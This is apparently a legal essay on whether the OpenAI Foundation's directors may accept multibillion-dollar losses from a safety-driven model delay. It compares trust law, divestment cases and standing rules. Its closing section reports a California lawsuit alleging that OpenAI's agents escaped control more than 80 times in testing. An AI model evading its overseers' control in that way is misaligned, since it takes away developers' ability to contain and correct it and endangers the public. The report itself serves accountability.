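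But the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still appoint OpenAI Group's directors. The shares mainly provide money for grants, so they are more like shares in a commercial hospital chain that a medical charity doesn't run but invests in to fund its grants.

The hospital comparison can't be defended just by saying that paying for grants is itself a charitable purpose. By that reasoning, every government bond owned by a charity would be a program-related asset, and the prudence rules would apply to almost nothing. Cornell notes that New York's version of the act says "programmatic purpose" instead of "charitable purpose" to prevent this argument. Under the official comments, the act also covers an asset that a charity holds mainly as an investment and that has only a "tangential tie" to the charity's purpose.

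The most convincing approach is to classify the shares separately, with the Class N shares as a program-related asset and the ordinary shares as a mission-related investment. The warrant, whose value depends on the share price, looks even more like an investment. A charity could instead call the whole holding both an investment and a program-related asset, since an asset can serve two purposes under the official comments, but the act would still require it to decide which purpose is the main one.

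An awkward case remains, in which the SSC may use the Foundation's control to stop a release and so reduce the value of the Foundation's ordinary shares. If the decision is part of running a program, the eight factors do not apply, and the committee needs only to avoid waste. For example, it might ask whether a restricted rollout would be as safe as a full delay and cost less. If the decision is part of managing an investment, the directors should be able to show that they considered both the $18 billion loss and the stake's special value to the mission.

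Neither classification creates a duty to avoid the loss. An opponent of the delay who treats the Foundation as a prudent investor would also have to explain why a prudent investor would keep almost all its assets in one company.

### What the tax authorities allow private foundations

For a long time, people who ran charities doubted that they could invest for anything but profit. Cornell recounts that in the 1960s a colleague suggested to John McCloy of the Ford Foundation that it use some of its investments for social purposes. McCloy said, "It's a nice idea, but it ain't going anywhere," because he thought the plan would break the rules for prudent investors.

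In 1969 Congress began taxing private foundations on investments that jeopardize their charitable purposes, but it made an exception for program-related investments. Foundations still did not know whether they would owe the tax on a mission-related investment, which serves their charitable purposes but also seeks a profit, perhaps a smaller one than they could earn elsewhere. In *Notice 2015-62* (2015), the IRS said that managers "are not required to select only investments that offer the highest rates of return" and may consider how an investment relates to the foundation's purposes. A foundation that accepts a lower expected return to further those purposes won't owe the tax, so long as its managers use ordinary care.

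The notice does not bind the OpenAI Foundation, because it concerns a tax on private foundations and the OpenAI Foundation is a public charity. Avoiding a tax also does not prove that directors have met their duties under state law. The notice is also about choosing investments, whereas a safety delay changes what a company does after the charity has invested in it.

The IRS standard for private foundations is still persuasive for public charities. The IRS described it as consistent with state investment law and cited the factor about an asset's special value to a charity. Congress also placed tighter limits on private foundations than on public charities, because it worried about the families and companies that typically control them. It would be surprising if private foundations could accept a lower return for their purposes and public charities could not.

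Managers of a private foundation have to provide for its short-term and long-term financial needs. If a charity needed to sell shares next month to pay for vaccines, its managers would have to be more careful about a loss than those of a charity with decades of grants in reserve. For now, the OpenAI Foundation is like the second charity.

### Two English cases

English courts have more directly addressed the similar question of how much money a charity may give up for its principles. Their decisions don't bind American courts, and they rest on trust law, which the Delaware Supreme Court declined to apply to the Kirby foundation.

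In *Harries v Church Commissioners for England* (1991), Richard Harries, the Bishop of Oxford, challenged the body that managed investments to help pay the Church of England's clergy. He wanted it to give more weight to Christian ethics, even if it earned less. The judge, Sir Donald Nicholls, refused the declaration Harries sought. Nicholls started from the position that charities usually need money and can do more with more of it, so trustees should normally seek the best return they can prudently get.

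This is close to the second and third steps of the forgone-grants argument, and it is probably true of most charities. A homeless shelter with an extra £100,000 can usually help more people. But the OpenAI Foundation isn't a typical charity, because it can't yet spend most of its money and it controls a company whose products may greatly affect the people it serves.

Nicholls also recognized exceptions. A charity could refuse an investment that conflicted directly with its purpose, such as tobacco shares for a cancer charity. The law firm Stone King describes another exception, for investments that might drive away donors or make people unwilling to accept the charity's help. Trustees had to compare that damage with the money the charity would lose by avoiding the investment. They could also exclude investments if doing so carried no risk of significant financial harm.

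*Trustees Investing using Wider Considerations*, a summary of the judgment, reports that beyond such cases, Nicholls thought trustees were "bound or entitled" to accept a financial disadvantage for ethical reasons only in extremely limited circumstances. A serious safety delay probably fits even his narrow exceptions. If a charity set up to make AI safe and beneficial earns money from a model it believes is dangerous, that directly conflicts with its purpose, much as earning money from cigarettes does for a cancer charity.

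Thirty-one years later, the High Court considered a broader policy in *Butler-Sloss and ors v Charity Commission for England and Wales and anor* (2022). The Ashden Trust and the Mark Leonard Trust, two Sainsbury family charities with about £42 million and £22 million in assets, spent much of their money on protecting the environment. Their trustees wanted to avoid investments that were out of line with the Paris climate agreement, which excluded more than half of all publicly traded companies. They still aimed to beat inflation by four percentage points a year after fees.

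The court allowed the policy. Trustees must use their investment powers to further the charity's purposes, which normally means seeking the highest return (Somers-Joce and Koch, 2022). But they have discretion to exclude investments that conflict with those purposes. In doing so, they must balance "the extent of the potential conflict against the risk of financial detriment", according to the judge's summary, quoted in the Charity Commission's *Government response*. If they do this properly and adopt a reasonable policy, nobody can fault them, even if a court would have chosen differently.

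*Ethical Investment by Charity Trustees*, an academic commentary, concludes that the case gives trustees more discretion than lawyers had thought. Macfarlanes' *Responsible investment and charities* notes that the decision also matters to charities that have nothing to do with the environment.

If the Foundation's full board applied this test to a delay costing $18 billion, it would have to consider a one-time loss of 7.2% of the Foundation's stake. For comparison, a charity that earned half a percentage point less every year would have about 7% less after 15 years than it otherwise would. An ethical investment policy could easily have this effect, but so gradually that no one would notice the loss on any particular day. Whether the loss from the delay is reasonable depends on how much harm the delay is likely to prevent.

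The Foundation also has more power to prevent harm than the English trustees did. The High Court noted that the trustees had kept single shares in fossil fuel companies to press for greener policies at shareholder meetings. One share would have let them speak, but the companies could have ignored them. The SSC can halt a release, so the Foundation can be much more confident that its loss will achieve something.

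The *Butler-Sloss* test gives some support to the weak version of the forgone-grants argument, because trustees who balance a conflict against a financial loss have to take the loss seriously. Outside safety and security decisions, a Foundation director who refused even to ask how much a choice would cost the charity might be failing to take proper care.

### The danger of trustees' own preferences

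The strongest objection to mission investing is that trustees may use it to pursue their own causes with someone else's money. Nicholls warned that trustees must not use investments for "making moral statements at the expense of the charity". The American law professors Max Schanzenbach and Robert Sitkoff argue that in a trust for private beneficiaries, such as a pension fund, a trustee who gives up returns to benefit outsiders is disloyal, however good the cause. If a teachers' pension fund accepts lower returns to help save rainforests, retired teachers pay for a cause they may not support.

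This objection has less force against charities, because their directors owe loyalty to a purpose. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff accept that a charity may seek social benefits through its investments if those benefits fall within its own purpose. A rainforest charity may therefore invest for the sake of protecting rainforests, even though the pension fund may not. The dispute is then about whether a particular benefit falls within the charity's purpose or is only something its directors like.

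Whether a charity may accept a lower return for its purpose is fairly easy to decide when the purpose is narrow. But the Foundation's purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and directors could describe almost any moral preference as part of that. If a director who dislikes advertising wanted to hold back a model that shows people ads, she might sincerely believe that humanity would be better off without it, but the charity would lose money because of her taste.

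*Butler-Sloss* does not solve this problem. The two trusts' founding documents allowed them to support any charitable cause, and the trustees themselves had chosen to concentrate on the environment and people in need. They then relied on those purposes to justify earning less. The court let them do so, although their long record of environmental grants made it hard to accuse them of inventing a purpose to suit their investments.

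A safety delay is easier to defend than the director's objection to advertising, because the Foundation's certificate specifically mentions developing AI safely. But directors could still use safety as an excuse. A director who regrets that OpenAI builds powerful AI at all might find something worrying in every test result. The SSC could guard against this by stating what danger it is trying to prevent and what would persuade it to end the delay, since a delay based only on general unease could go on indefinitely. For example, if a model can help amateurs make a biological weapon, the committee can ask for safeguards that prevent this and test whether they work.

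The same suspicion should apply to a director who opposes a delay in the name of medical research but has never asked which grants it would cancel.

### Whether permission becomes a duty

The law seems to allow the Foundation to accept a lower return for its purpose, but that does not settle whether it ever has to. Stone King explains that after *Harries*, English lawyers were unsure whether charities were forbidden to hold investments that conflicted directly with their purposes. In *Butler-Sloss*, the court left the matter to trustees' discretion. An environmental charity may therefore sell its oil shares at some financial cost, but it doesn't automatically break the law by keeping them if it weighs the question properly.

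A charity's founding documents can remove this choice. New Square Chambers' *Charities Ethical Investments Update* (2022) notes that a trust deed may exclude specific investments. The mission-only rule similarly limits discretion, but it appears in the company's charter and excludes a reason from consideration rather than forbidding an investment.

The prudent management act does not require a charity's directors to accept a loss for the charity's purposes. They must consider those purposes and the stake's special value to the purposes, but they can still decide against accepting a loss. A duty to accept one is more likely to come from *Oberly v. Kirby*, which bars directors from taking an action that poses an identifiable threat to the charity's goals.

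Suppose the SSC finds that a model would probably help criminals shut down hospitals, and it halts the release. The Foundation's directors would have to accept the financial loss. If they instead replaced the committee's members to get the model released and rescue the share price, they would very clearly be putting the charity's assets ahead of its goals.

Most decisions will be less clear. If six months of extra work would reduce the chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1%, careful directors might disagree about whether to wait or release the model. A court would probably accept either decision, provided the directors had informed themselves and followed the mission-only rule where it applied.

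But an individual director owes her loyalty to the mission, so if she believes waiting would serve it better, she has to vote to wait, even though a court would not punish her for voting the other way. The law gives her discretion because judges are badly placed to decide how dangerous an AI model is, but it does not entitle her to choose the option she thinks is worse for humanity.

The same loyalty could sometimes require her to protect the stake. Suppose the full board is considering whether OpenAI should sell a profitable business that has no bearing on safety. If she concludes that keeping it would fund grants that do more for the mission than the sale would, she should vote to keep it. Her duty to protect the stake would still depend on what the grants could do for the mission.

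## What divestment campaigns show about giving up returns

The law lets a charity accept a lower return to serve its purpose, but doesn't specify how much lower. Some evidence comes from divestment campaigns, which for decades have asked universities, foundations and pension funds to sell or refuse to hold certain investments on ethical or mission grounds. Opponents have usually replied that this would cost too much.

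### Baltimore's pension funds

In 1986 Baltimore's city council ordered the city's three employee pension systems to sell their investments in companies that did business in apartheid South Africa and in banks that lent money there. The systems held about $1.2 billion. Their trustees sued the city, arguing that the order changed their duties of prudence and loyalty to pensioners.

The order ruled out 120 of the 500 companies in the Standard & Poor's index, and those companies made up about 40% of the index's value. The pension systems would have to sell 47% of their shares. Even so, the trial judge expected the cost to be small. He estimated the one-time cost of trading at $750,000, or one-sixteenth of 1% of the systems' assets. After that, divestment would cost $1.2 million a year, or a tenth of 1%. Most of the yearly cost would come from lower interest on short-term cash, and the rest from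 extra brokers' commissions.

The city's expert estimated the one-time cost at $540,000, while the trustees' expert estimated between $4.4 million and $5.5 million, partly because he thought such large sales would lower share prices. Even his highest estimate was less than 0.5% of the assets.

All these figures were forecasts. The trial took place in the summer of 1987, before the two larger systems' two-year selling period had begun. No witness would say that the systems' shares would earn less after divestment, but funds that avoided South Africa had existed for less than three years, which the experts thought too short to prove anything.

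Writing for Maryland's highest court, Eldridge (1989) upheld the order in *Board of Trustees of the Employees' Retirement System v. Mayor of Baltimore City*. He held that trustees don't breach their duty of prudence by considering the social consequences of an investment if the cost is de minimis, or too small to matter legally. They ordinarily don't breach their duty of loyalty either. He acknowledged that the cost might be large in dollars, but he compared it with the systems' total assets. He also gave weight to a provision that let the trustees suspend divestment for 90 days at a time if it was becoming imprudent.

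A pension fund's members may not share the city council's views on South Africa. If its trustees may still accept a small loss for the sake of conscience, a charity should have at least as much freedom to do so when its own purpose is at stake. But Baltimore's trustees, unlike the OpenAI Foundation's directors, were following an elected council's order. The council had also put some of the city's own money at risk, because the city received half of any investment return above 10%.

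The law on charities was less clear at the time. Eldridge mentions an Oregon case in which a trial court ruled that the trustees of a charitable trust did not have to follow a university's resolution to divest from South Africa, because divesting would break the state's rule on prudent investing. An appeals court reversed that decision, but only because the plaintiffs had no right to sue.

### Harvard changes its mind

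In 2013 Harvard's president, Drew Faust, refused students' requests to sell the university's investments in fossil fuel companies. In Harvard's *Fossil Fuel Divestment Statement*, she wrote that excluding such a large part of the economy would come "at a substantial economic cost", but gave no figure. The endowment paid for more than a third of the university's spending, so she expected lower returns to mean less money for students and research. Her reasoning resembles the forgone-grants argument, except that Harvard was already spending its endowment income on a large scale.

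Faust also argued that donors had given the money for education and research, and that Harvard should not use it for other ends, however worthy. Finally, she doubted that selling would achieve much. She expected other investors to buy the shares, with little effect on the companies, and Harvard to lose whatever influence it had as a shareholder.

Seven students sued Harvard over its fossil fuel investments in November 2014. They claimed that the university was mismanaging charitable funds, and they asked the court to recognize a new legal wrong of intentionally investing in abnormally dangerous activities. A judge dismissed the case in March 2015, and the Massachusetts Appeals Court upheld the dismissal in October 2016. In *Harvard Climate Justice Coalition v. President and Fellows of Harvard College*, Cypher (2016) explained that the mismanagement claim failed because the students lacked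 standing, the legal right to bring it. The court never decided what Harvard's duties required, although The Harvard Crimson (2016) reported the decision as a ruling that the law did not require Harvard to divest. The case therefore offers little help to either side in a dispute over a safety delay.

Faust's successor, Lawrence Bacow, announced a different policy in September 2021. In Harvard's *Climate Change* update, he wrote that the endowment had no direct investments in companies that explore for or develop fossil fuel reserves and did not intend to make any. It still had indirect holdings through private equity funds, worth less than 2% of the endowment, which would end as the funds wound up.

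Bacow wrote that such investments were no longer prudent, given the need to move the economy away from carbon and Harvard's responsibility to support its teaching and research over the long term. He did not present the decision as a sacrifice. He also had less to give up than Faust. According to Corporate Knights (2021), fossil fuels had fallen from 11% of the portfolio in 2008 to 2% by the end of 2020, before the policy changed.

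Harvard published no estimate of what the change would cost, and Bacow's reasoning suggests that he expected it to cost nothing. Faust and Bacow agreed that the endowment should support Harvard's academic work but disagreed about whether investing in fossil fuels was a good way to do so. Harvard therefore isn't an example of a charity that knowingly accepted a lower return.

### The Rockefeller Brothers Fund

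The Rockefeller Brothers Fund, a foundation set up in 1940 by grandsons of the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller, came closer to accepting one. By 2010 it was spending its entire sustainable development budget on climate change, while part of its endowment was invested in oil, gas and coal. In 2014 its trustees decided to sell those investments. The fund's *Fossil Fuel Divestment* reports that these holdings made up 6.6% of the portfolio that April and 0.1% in March 2026.

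To make room for the new policy, the Rockefeller Brothers Fund changed its investment goal from "maximize annualized returns" to preserving the endowment's value after inflation. The fund's *Mission-Aligned Investing* (2025) explains that this gave its investment committee more freedom to consider factors other than the highest possible return. The trustees thus accepted the possibility of a lower return before they knew the outcome. They also had financial reasons to sell, because they thought limits on carbon emissions would leave many oil, gas and coal reserves worthless.

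The foundation relied on New York's version of the prudent management act as its legal basis. The Rockefeller Brothers Fund's *Investment Policy Statement* (2024) repeats the act's factors and requires a diversified portfolio.

In the five years to the end of 2019, the foundation earned 7.76% a year after fees. A mix of 70% stocks and 30% bonds that included fossil fuel companies earned 6.71%, according to Climate Action. Divestment could account for the whole difference only if the investments that replaced the fossil fuels had done about 16 percentage points better every year. Oil and gas shares did badly in that period, so avoiding them probably helped. But the higher return may also have come from the foundation's investments in private companies, hedge funds and property, which the stock and bond mix left out, or from good choices by its managers.

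The investment policy also defines a version of the benchmark without fossil fuels. The difference in returns between the two benchmarks would better show what avoiding fossil fuels cost or earned, because it would leave out the managers' other choices. The published comparison uses only the ordinary benchmark.

CIO's *Review Finds Impact Investing, Fossil Fuel Divestment Do Not Harm Returns* describes a later report by a consultant that gives the same return, 7.76% a year, for the ten years to the end of 2024. Both figures can be right only if the foundation also earned about 7.76% a year from 2020 to 2024, which is possible but would be quite a coincidence.

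The endowment's size is not a reliable measure of its returns either, because grants reduce it and any new gifts increase it. The endowment grew from $852 million in mid-2014 to $1.39 billion in May 2026, according to the Rockefeller Brothers Fund's *Monthly report* (2026).

Geraldine Watson, who runs the foundation's finances, told CIO that the foundation wanted to refute people who say "you have to be willing to lose money to do this good work". If it can do that work without losing money, the foundation is a poor precedent for a charity that expects to lose billions.

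### How much divestment costs

A single fund's results can't be used to separate the effect of divestment from luck, so economists have compared hypothetical portfolios over much longer periods. *Fossil Fuel Divestment and Portfolio Performance*, a 2018 paper by Arjan Trinks and three colleagues in *Ecological Economics*, compared portfolios of US shares with and without fossil fuel companies from 1927 to 2016. It found that excluding those companies did not seem to harm performance. Fossil fuel shares had not beaten the market after adjustment for risk, and a portfolio without them was still well diversified.

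Daniel Fischel, a legal scholar and economic consultant, reached the opposite conclusion in a 2015 report that the Independent Petroleum Association of America paid for. He compared two hypothetical portfolios over 50 years and found that the one without energy shares earned 0.7 percentage points less a year, or 0.5 points less after he adjusted for risk. The oil industry's interest in this result doesn't make it wrong. The findings may differ partly because the studies cover different years. Oil prices fell sharply in 2014 and stayed low through 2016, at the very end of the longer study.

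A loss of 0.7 percentage points a year would, over 50 years, leave an endowment more than a quarter smaller than it would otherwise have been. A charity that took Fischel's estimate seriously and divested anyway would be making a real sacrifice, though it could reverse its decision at any time by buying the shares back.

### The chocolate company that a charity could not sell

Unlike these investors, who didn't control the companies whose shares they sold, the Milton Hershey School Trust controlled the chocolate company Hershey. The trust pays for a boarding school in Pennsylvania for children from poor families. In 2002 it held about 31% of Hershey's shares and more than three-quarters of the votes, and those shares made up more than half of its assets.

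In July 2002 the trustees announced that they were considering selling the company to diversify. Hershey's share price jumped from $62.50 to $78.30. The chewing gum company Wrigley later offered about $12.5 billion, or $89 a share, 42% above the price before the announcement.

People in the town of Hershey feared that a buyer would close factories. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, went to court to stop the sale because it might harm the community, and the court temporarily blocked it. In September the trustees voted 10 to 7 to reject the offers, and the share price fell to $65.

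Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff measured the cost with an event study in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008). They found that the announcement of the sale raised the value of Hershey's shares by more than 25% and that its cancellation lowered it by almost 12%. They estimated that the attorney general's intervention cost the trust roughly $850 million and all the shareholders together about $2.7 billion. Hershey's shares later rose well above Wrigley's offer, but many of the shares that the trust could have bought with the money also rose substantially.

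The trustees put their purpose before money only because Fisher and the court forced them to, and many of the benefits went to workers and townspeople rather than to the school's pupils. Opponents of a safety delay could therefore use the case as a warning against officials making a charity give up wealth for other people's benefit.

But a safety delay protects people who are among the OpenAI Foundation's own beneficiaries. If Pennsylvania could make a school give up a large premium to protect a town, the Foundation may presumably accept a similar loss to protect the people it serves.

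The Foundation can also reduce its risk more freely than the Hershey trustees could. The trustees could not sell most of their shares without giving up control, which Wrigley wanted to buy and the town wanted to keep. The Foundation's Class N shares would let it keep control even if it sold many of its ordinary shares to buy other investments.

### How far the comparison with OpenAI holds

A divesting endowment swaps one asset for another. For every $1 million of shares Baltimore's trustees sold in companies that operated in South Africa, they would receive about $1 million to reinvest. They would lose only the trading costs and any difference between the old and new investments' returns. Eldridge relied on this, pointing out that the trustees could still find "economically competitive" substitutes.

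After a safety delay, by contrast, the Foundation still owns the same shares, and they may be worth less. It can't replace them without selling them at the lower price. It also owns almost nothing else, whereas the Rockefeller Brothers Fund's policy limits private companies of all kinds to 30% of its portfolio.

The table shows the losses from these cases applied to a $250 billion stake, next to the earlier estimates for postponing all of OpenAI's income. Those estimates exclude any customers lost or accidents avoided.

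| Source of the loss | Size of the loss | Equivalent for a $250 billion stake |
|---|---|---|
| Baltimore, one-time cost | 0.06% of assets | About $160 million |
| Baltimore, yearly cost | 0.1% of assets | $250 million a year |
| Fischel's estimate for fossil fuels | 0.7 percentage points a year | $1.75 billion in the first year |
| Two-week delay | 0.6% of the stake, once | $1.4 billion |
| Six-month delay | 7.2% of the stake, once | $18 billion |
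| Hershey, after the sale was cancelled | Almost 12% of the share price, once | Almost $30 billion |

Relative to fund size, even the two-week delay would cost about nine times as much as Baltimore's one-time cost. The pension systems would have needed about 75 years to lose 7.2% of their value at Baltimore's yearly rate, or about 11 years at Fischel's. A director defending a six-month delay under the Baltimore rule would therefore have trouble calling the loss de minimis.

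An opponent of a delay could argue, with some truth, that charities act on their principles only when it costs them little. The City of Baltimore's later pension rules on companies linked to Sudan, set out in its code, still list "the economic impact of the divestment from the portfolio" among the factors for trustees to consider. By contrast, the mission-only rule for OpenAI's safety decisions excludes stockholders' financial interests.

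But divestment costs investors little for much the same reason that it achieves little directly. When Harvard sells an oil company's shares, somebody else buys them and the company goes on drilling. If enough investors sell, the company may find it harder to raise money, or its embarrassed managers may change course. Campaigners also hope to influence voters and politicians. These effects are possible, but no single endowment can count on them.

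By contrast, a delay by the SSC keeps criminals from using a dangerous model until the delay ends, although they may find another company's model. A charity could reasonably accept a much larger loss for this than for a sale of shares that might change nothing. Suppose divesting costs an endowment $10 million and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing some serious harm, while a delay costs $10 billion and has a 1 in 5 chance of preventing the same harm. The delay costs 1,000 times as much but is 2,000 times as likely to work, so it does twice as much good per dollar.

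Faust's objections to divestment are also much weaker here. She thought that shareholders should use their influence over companies rather than sell their shares, and the Foundation has far more influence over OpenAI than Harvard ever had over an oil company. She objected to using an academic endowment for non-academic purposes, but developing AI safely is part of the Foundation's own purpose.

The Rockefeller Brothers Fund's change of goal may be a more useful example for the Foundation than the fund's returns. If the Foundation's directors aimed to preserve the value of what they received in October 2025 rather than maximize it, they could accept a fall from $250 billion to $232 billion, because the stake would still be worth far more than the original $130 billion. That starting point is arbitrary, as an opponent might object, and the stake would have been worth more without the delay,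 but a goal of preservation doesn't require directors to capture every possible gain.

These cases give the directors some support for putting purpose or conscience ahead of the highest return. Together with *Butler-Sloss*, they make it hard to argue that a charity must always choose the more profitable course. But no charity in these cases freely accepted a loss of several percent on a single holding that made up nearly all its wealth. The Hershey trust's loss was that large, but it came after a court order, and seven of the 17 trustees still voted against giving up the sale.

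## Who could challenge a delay, or a refusal to delay

Suppose the SSC holds a model back for six months and the Foundation's stake loses $18 billion. Or suppose it lets OpenAI release the model on time, and its minutes list the medical research that would have been lost to a delay as one of the reasons. Many people might object to either decision, but few could take the directors to court. Anyone who sues needs standing, which the Harvard students lacked, and then has to overcome the deference judges show to directors.

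### The business judgment rule

Under the business judgment rule, Delaware judges presume that directors who made a business decision informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that the decision served the company. A challenger can overcome this presumption by showing, for example, that most of the directors had a personal interest in the outcome, that they were grossly careless or that they acted in bad faith. The directors then usually have to prove that the decision was fair. If the presumption stands, the court will uphold any decision with a rational purpose, however badly it turned out. Under *Oberly v. Kirby*, a charity's directors get much the same protection.

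A challenger would probably look for personal interests first. *OpenAI Report Card* points to a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, own shares. If a delay would reduce OpenAI's orders from Cerebras, a challenger could argue that both directors stood to gain from releasing the model.

The rule protects directors who choose among lawful options, but not those who knowingly do something the company's certificate forbids. The mission-only rule is part of OpenAI Group's certificate, so it helps directors who delay a model for safety and leaves those who refuse a delay for financial reasons open to challenge.

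### If the directors delay

Microsoft would be the strongest opponent of a delay. If it still owned 27% of OpenAI Group, it would lose about $19 billion from a delay that reduced the company's value by $72 billion. It could claim that the directors had failed to balance stockholders' interests against the public benefit, as section 365 requires. Section 367 allows such a claim only from stockholders who together own at least 2% of the company's shares when they sue. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, 2% is worth $25 billion, so employees with shares would need many colleagues to join them.

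The threshold for suing will fall sharply if OpenAI goes public. Stockholders of a listed company need 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the same valuation, $2 million would be 0.00016% of OpenAI's shares.

Such an investor would still have to explain why section 365's balancing requirement applied, since the mission-only rule replaces it for safety decisions. Her best argument would be that the delay had nothing to do with safety. Suppose engineers had fixed every known danger, but managers held the model back so that it wouldn't compete with another product, and called this a safety delay to avoid questions. Section 365 would then apply, but careful directors without a conflict of interest would probably still satisfy it.

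Winning might not help her much either. Stockholders who say that directors harmed the company usually have to sue on its behalf, in a derivative suit. Any damages go to the company, and no group of directors could pay $72 billion. Delaware also lets a company's certificate of incorporation excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith, and most large companies' certificates do. A judge could in theory order an end to the delay, but few would want to force the release of a model that a safety committee considered dangerous.

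The attorneys general could claim, on behalf of the Foundation's beneficiaries, that the directors had jeopardized its assets, but they would then have to explain why they themselves had insisted on the mission-only rule. They would have a much better case against a corrupt delay. If a director voted to hold a model back because she owned shares in a rival, she would have breached her duty of loyalty, and an attorney general could seek her removal and make her give up her gains.

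A laboratory with a signed grant agreement could sue for the money if the Foundation failed to pay, but it could not force the release of the model. A laboratory that had only hoped to apply would have no claim. Most patients who might have benefited from the research could not sue either, because charity law generally leaves such complaints to the attorney general. Courts sometimes make an exception for a small, identifiable group with a special interest in a charity, such as the residents of a retirement home that it runs. Hardly anyone would qualify for that exception here, because the Foundation exists to benefit all of humanity.

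### If the directors refuse and cite lost grants

Board minutes that mentioned lost grants would give a challenger unusually good evidence because, on the strict reading of the mission-only rule, they would show that the directors considered something the rule forbids. The directors could answer that grants are part of the mission. If they sincerely believed this and had taken legal advice, a court would be less likely to find bad faith, but it could still stop the release.

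The attorneys general are the most likely to challenge a refusal to delay. Not For Private Gain argues that they can intervene if the Safety and Security Committee fails to halt a dangerous release for commercial reasons. They could ask a court to block the release, to make the committee decide again without considering the charity's financial stake, or to remove directors. Damages would be a poor remedy, because the refusal may have made the charity richer.

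California's attorney general also has rights under the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Department of Justice (2025). OpenAI must:

- make senior executives available to meet his office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year;
- give him the unpublished contract on the SSC's approval right;
- pay for experts to review the major structural changes that require 21 days' notice;
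- publish a report on the company's progress toward its mission at least once a year.

The Superior Court in San Francisco hears disputes about the memorandum, and California's attorney general kept all his other legal powers. According to Not For Private Gain, Delaware's attorney general has similar rights to meetings and notice.

None of these terms requires OpenAI to report that the SSC considered a delay and rejected it. If the committee approved a release the day after a quarterly meeting, the attorney general might not hear its reasons for three months, if at all. A court could still order OpenAI to withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but this would not undo a cyberattack that criminals had already carried out with the model.

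Section 367 may be less of an obstacle to stockholders in this dispute. It covers lawsuits to enforce the balance that section 365 requires. A claim that directors broke the mission-only rule is arguably a different matter, so a smaller stockholder might be able to bring it. After a listing, a safety campaigner could buy a few shares in order to challenge a later dangerous release. She would generally have to buy them before the directors made the decision, because derivative suits are usually limited to people who owned shares at that time. Most other investors would have little reason to sue over a decision meant to protect the value of their shares.

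Under section 365, directors owe no duty to members of the public simply because those people have an interest in the company's public benefit. If criminals used the model to attack a hospital, the hospital could still sue OpenAI under ordinary injury law. It would have to prove that OpenAI was responsible for the damage, which might be difficult, but it would not need to know what the SSC thought about grants. California's attorney general can also authorize a private person to sue in the attorney general's name over a charity's conduct.

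### Donors and *Musk v. Altman*

Donors usually lose control of a gift once they have made it, but Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI tested an exception. He had given the nonprofit $38 million in its early years, and he claimed that this created a charitable trust, which would require OpenAI to use the money on the terms he attached. Fortune (2025) reported that Musk would have no standing to challenge the restructuring if there was no trust. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers indicated that if there was one, she would be inclined to stop OpenAI's business from leaving the nonprofit's control. In March 2025 she declined to block the restructuring before trial because the existence of a trust "remains a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

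In January 2026 the judge in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI allowed his charitable trust claim to go to trial. Musk said he had donated on condition that OpenAI be open source and remain a nonprofit. OpenAI argued that he had no standing because he had donated through an intermediary, but the judge disagreed, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports. A donor with evidence that his gift came with specific terms can therefore get such a claim to trial, at least in that court.

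Musk lost on 18 May because he had sued too late. The jury's verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, as The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* explains, and he did not sue until 2024. The Decoder (2026) notes that the jury answered only the questions about timing, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, or what that purpose requires.

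Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, though the judge suggested that the appeal might be hard to win, according to Fortune (2026). It is unclear whether he has filed it. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) describes an appeal in a separate case, in which his company xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

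A donor who objected to a refused delay could avoid Musk's problem by suing promptly, but would need to have made a gift with terms about safety. Few recent donors could have done so, because the nonprofit received almost nothing in contributions in 2024. A donor who objected to a delay would have to show that the gift required the charity to maintain its share price, which would be even harder.

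A donor can't count on the attorney general's help either. Musk named California Attorney General Bonta in his lawsuit against OpenAI, and in early 2025 Bonta asked the court to dismiss him from it (MLex, *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit*, 2025).

### When the directors give another reason

Directors who refuse a delay in order to protect grants are unlikely to record that reason. If they record only that the model's safeguards are adequate, a challenger has to prove that this wasn't the real reason, or at least not the only one. The challenger might find an email in which a director worries about the Foundation's stake, but the director could answer that she noticed the loss and then set it aside, as the mission-only rule requires. If the directors record no reason, courts still presume good faith under the business judgment rule.

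The evidence may also be hard to get. The memorandum doesn't require the SSC to record its reasons. Stockholders in a Delaware company can ask to see its records if they have credible grounds to suspect wrongdoing, but the SSC is part of the Foundation, which has no stockholders. An attorney general can issue subpoenas, though OpenAI may resist them or black out the most important passages.

Directors who delay a model for safety have less need to hide their reasons, because they can cite safety openly. The law thus gives a motive to keep quiet only to directors who would oppose a delay because of forgone grants. So the fact that no director has publicly made the forgone-grants argument is even weaker evidence that none of them finds it persuasive.

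### California's lawsuit

An attorney general can avoid the problem of motive by relying on laws unrelated to charities. Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 1 October, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued both the Foundation and OpenAI Group for unfair competition and public nuisance (conduct that harms or endangers a whole community).

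In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI kept testing dangerous models despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain them. He blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". He also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

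Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

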